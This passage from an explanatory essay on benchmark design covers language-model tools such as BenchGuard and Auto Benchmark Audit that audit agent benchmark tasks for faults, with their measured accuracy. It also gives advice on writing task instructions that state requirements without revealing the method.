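Language models can now do much of this checking, and two groups have compared the models' results with faults that people found independently. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which gives a model the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and asks it to find contradictions among them. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the instruction required molecules in a chemical notation, but the grading script checked for the drug name "Foscarnet". Several rounds of human review had missed this mismatch.

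*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which can also read the records of agents' attempts. The table gives results for 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, which experts had revised, and for Terminal-Bench 2, which its maintainers had repaired. All single-model results are for Claude Opus 4.6.

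| Auditor | Benchmark | Known faults it identified exactly | Share of its findings that exactly matched a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, one model | BIXBench | 13 of 24 (54.2%) | 38.7% |
| BenchGuard, five models combined | BIXBench | 20 of 24 (83.3%) | not calculated |
| ABA | BIXBench | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 50.0% |
| ABA | Terminal-Bench 2 | 14 of 21 (66.7%) | 58.3% |

A single model misses at least a third of the known faults, so a task may still be faulty even if the model reports no problems. The last column understates how often the auditors are right, because the experts' lists are incomplete. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution removed two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five of BenchGuard's models noticed this, but the experts who revised the task did not. When people checked 56 of ABA's most serious findings directly, they judged 73% correct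 and 91% at least partly correct.

Auditors also produce many warnings that matter little. Tu and colleagues reviewed 272 findings that matched none of the experts' revisions and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real faults. After they removed duplicates, five faults remained. Sorting the list took less than an hour, and the full audit with five models cost under $15, so a builder has little reason to skip one.

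These tools are well suited to catching the refund builder's mistake. Tu and colleagues attribute many unstated rules to *solution fixation*, in which an author becomes so attached to one solution that its arbitrary choices seem obvious. A model that compares the instruction with the reference program lacks this attachment and can flag that the number 30 appears only in the program. Models have more trouble with ambiguity in specialist language. The only BIXBench fault that all five models missed entirely was an unclear definition of "frequency ratio".

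Records of agents' attempts reveal further faults. Wang and colleagues ran ABA on eight benchmarks, with and without such records. On average, only about half of the serious faults it found with the records also counted as serious when it read the task files alone. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench now combine specifications, records and users' reports, and review the repairs that their auditing agents propose.

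ABA's cheaper method, which reads only the task files, flagged serious faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. This is a rough estimate, given the method's error rates. The figure also includes wrong answers and broken environments, so the share of tasks with unstated rules must be lower than the share with faults of any kind.

### Stating the rule without the method

Most of these checks end with the builder adding a sentence to the task, and too many added sentences can end up telling the agent how to do it. Bercovich blames builders who write a benchmark task as they would write a prompt. A prompt repeats things, warns of pitfalls and lists the steps to help the agent succeed, but a benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can succeed without that help. He wants the instructions to describe the end result in enough detail that "meeting [them] implies passing the tests".

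His own task of installing Windows XP on a simulated computer shows the difference. The instruction specifies the administrator account, the port for remote viewing and the screen that must be showing at the end, because the agent couldn't guess them. It leaves out the hard part, which is rebuilding the installation disc with a file that answers every question the installer would otherwise ask. An agent can work out that step from the goal.

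One of his tests may still be too narrow. It checks that the account exists by searching the disk for a picture that, he says, is there only if certain setup scripts ran. The instruction doesn't ask for scripts, so if there is another way to create the account, an agent that used it might meet every stated requirement and fail the test.

In the version of the refund task where the limit changes, the instruction needs to include the rule that each request keeps the limit that applied when the customer made it. If the instruction also included "save the current limit with each request as it arrives", it would reveal the method, and the task would no longer test whether the agent can find one.

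Narrow tests often lead to over-prescriptive instructions. In one task by García-Carrasco and colleagues, a heater keeps warming a chamber for a while after it is switched off. The temperature must never exceed 56 °C, and the agent's program has to switch the heater off early if the temperature is rising between 50 and 52 °C. Switching off early is a way to stay under the limit, but if the tests check for it directly, the description has to mention it to be fair, and this tells the agent how to handle the delay. A builder who wanted agents to work that out themselves could publish the limit and the heater's behaviour, and test only the temperature.

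Accepting several output formats is usually better than describing one at length. In BIXBench, an expert revised a question to require a decimal proportion instead of a percentage, although the grader already accepted both. Tu and colleagues consider the addition arguably unnecessary, and it could do harm if anyone later enforced it. Bercovich calls failures over such details clerical, because they measure compliance with a format rather than the skill the task is about.

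Bercovich prefers very short instructions, since every extra word could introduce an ambiguity or a detail that the tests don't check. He admits that he feels more strongly about this than most Terminal-Bench reviewers. He also assumes that an experienced engineer will understand what the author means, the same assumption the refund builder made about the 30-day rule. Writing a complete instruction first and shortening it afterwards is safer. The builder can delete a sentence if no test assertion depends on it and a reader couldn't reasonably understand the task differently without it.
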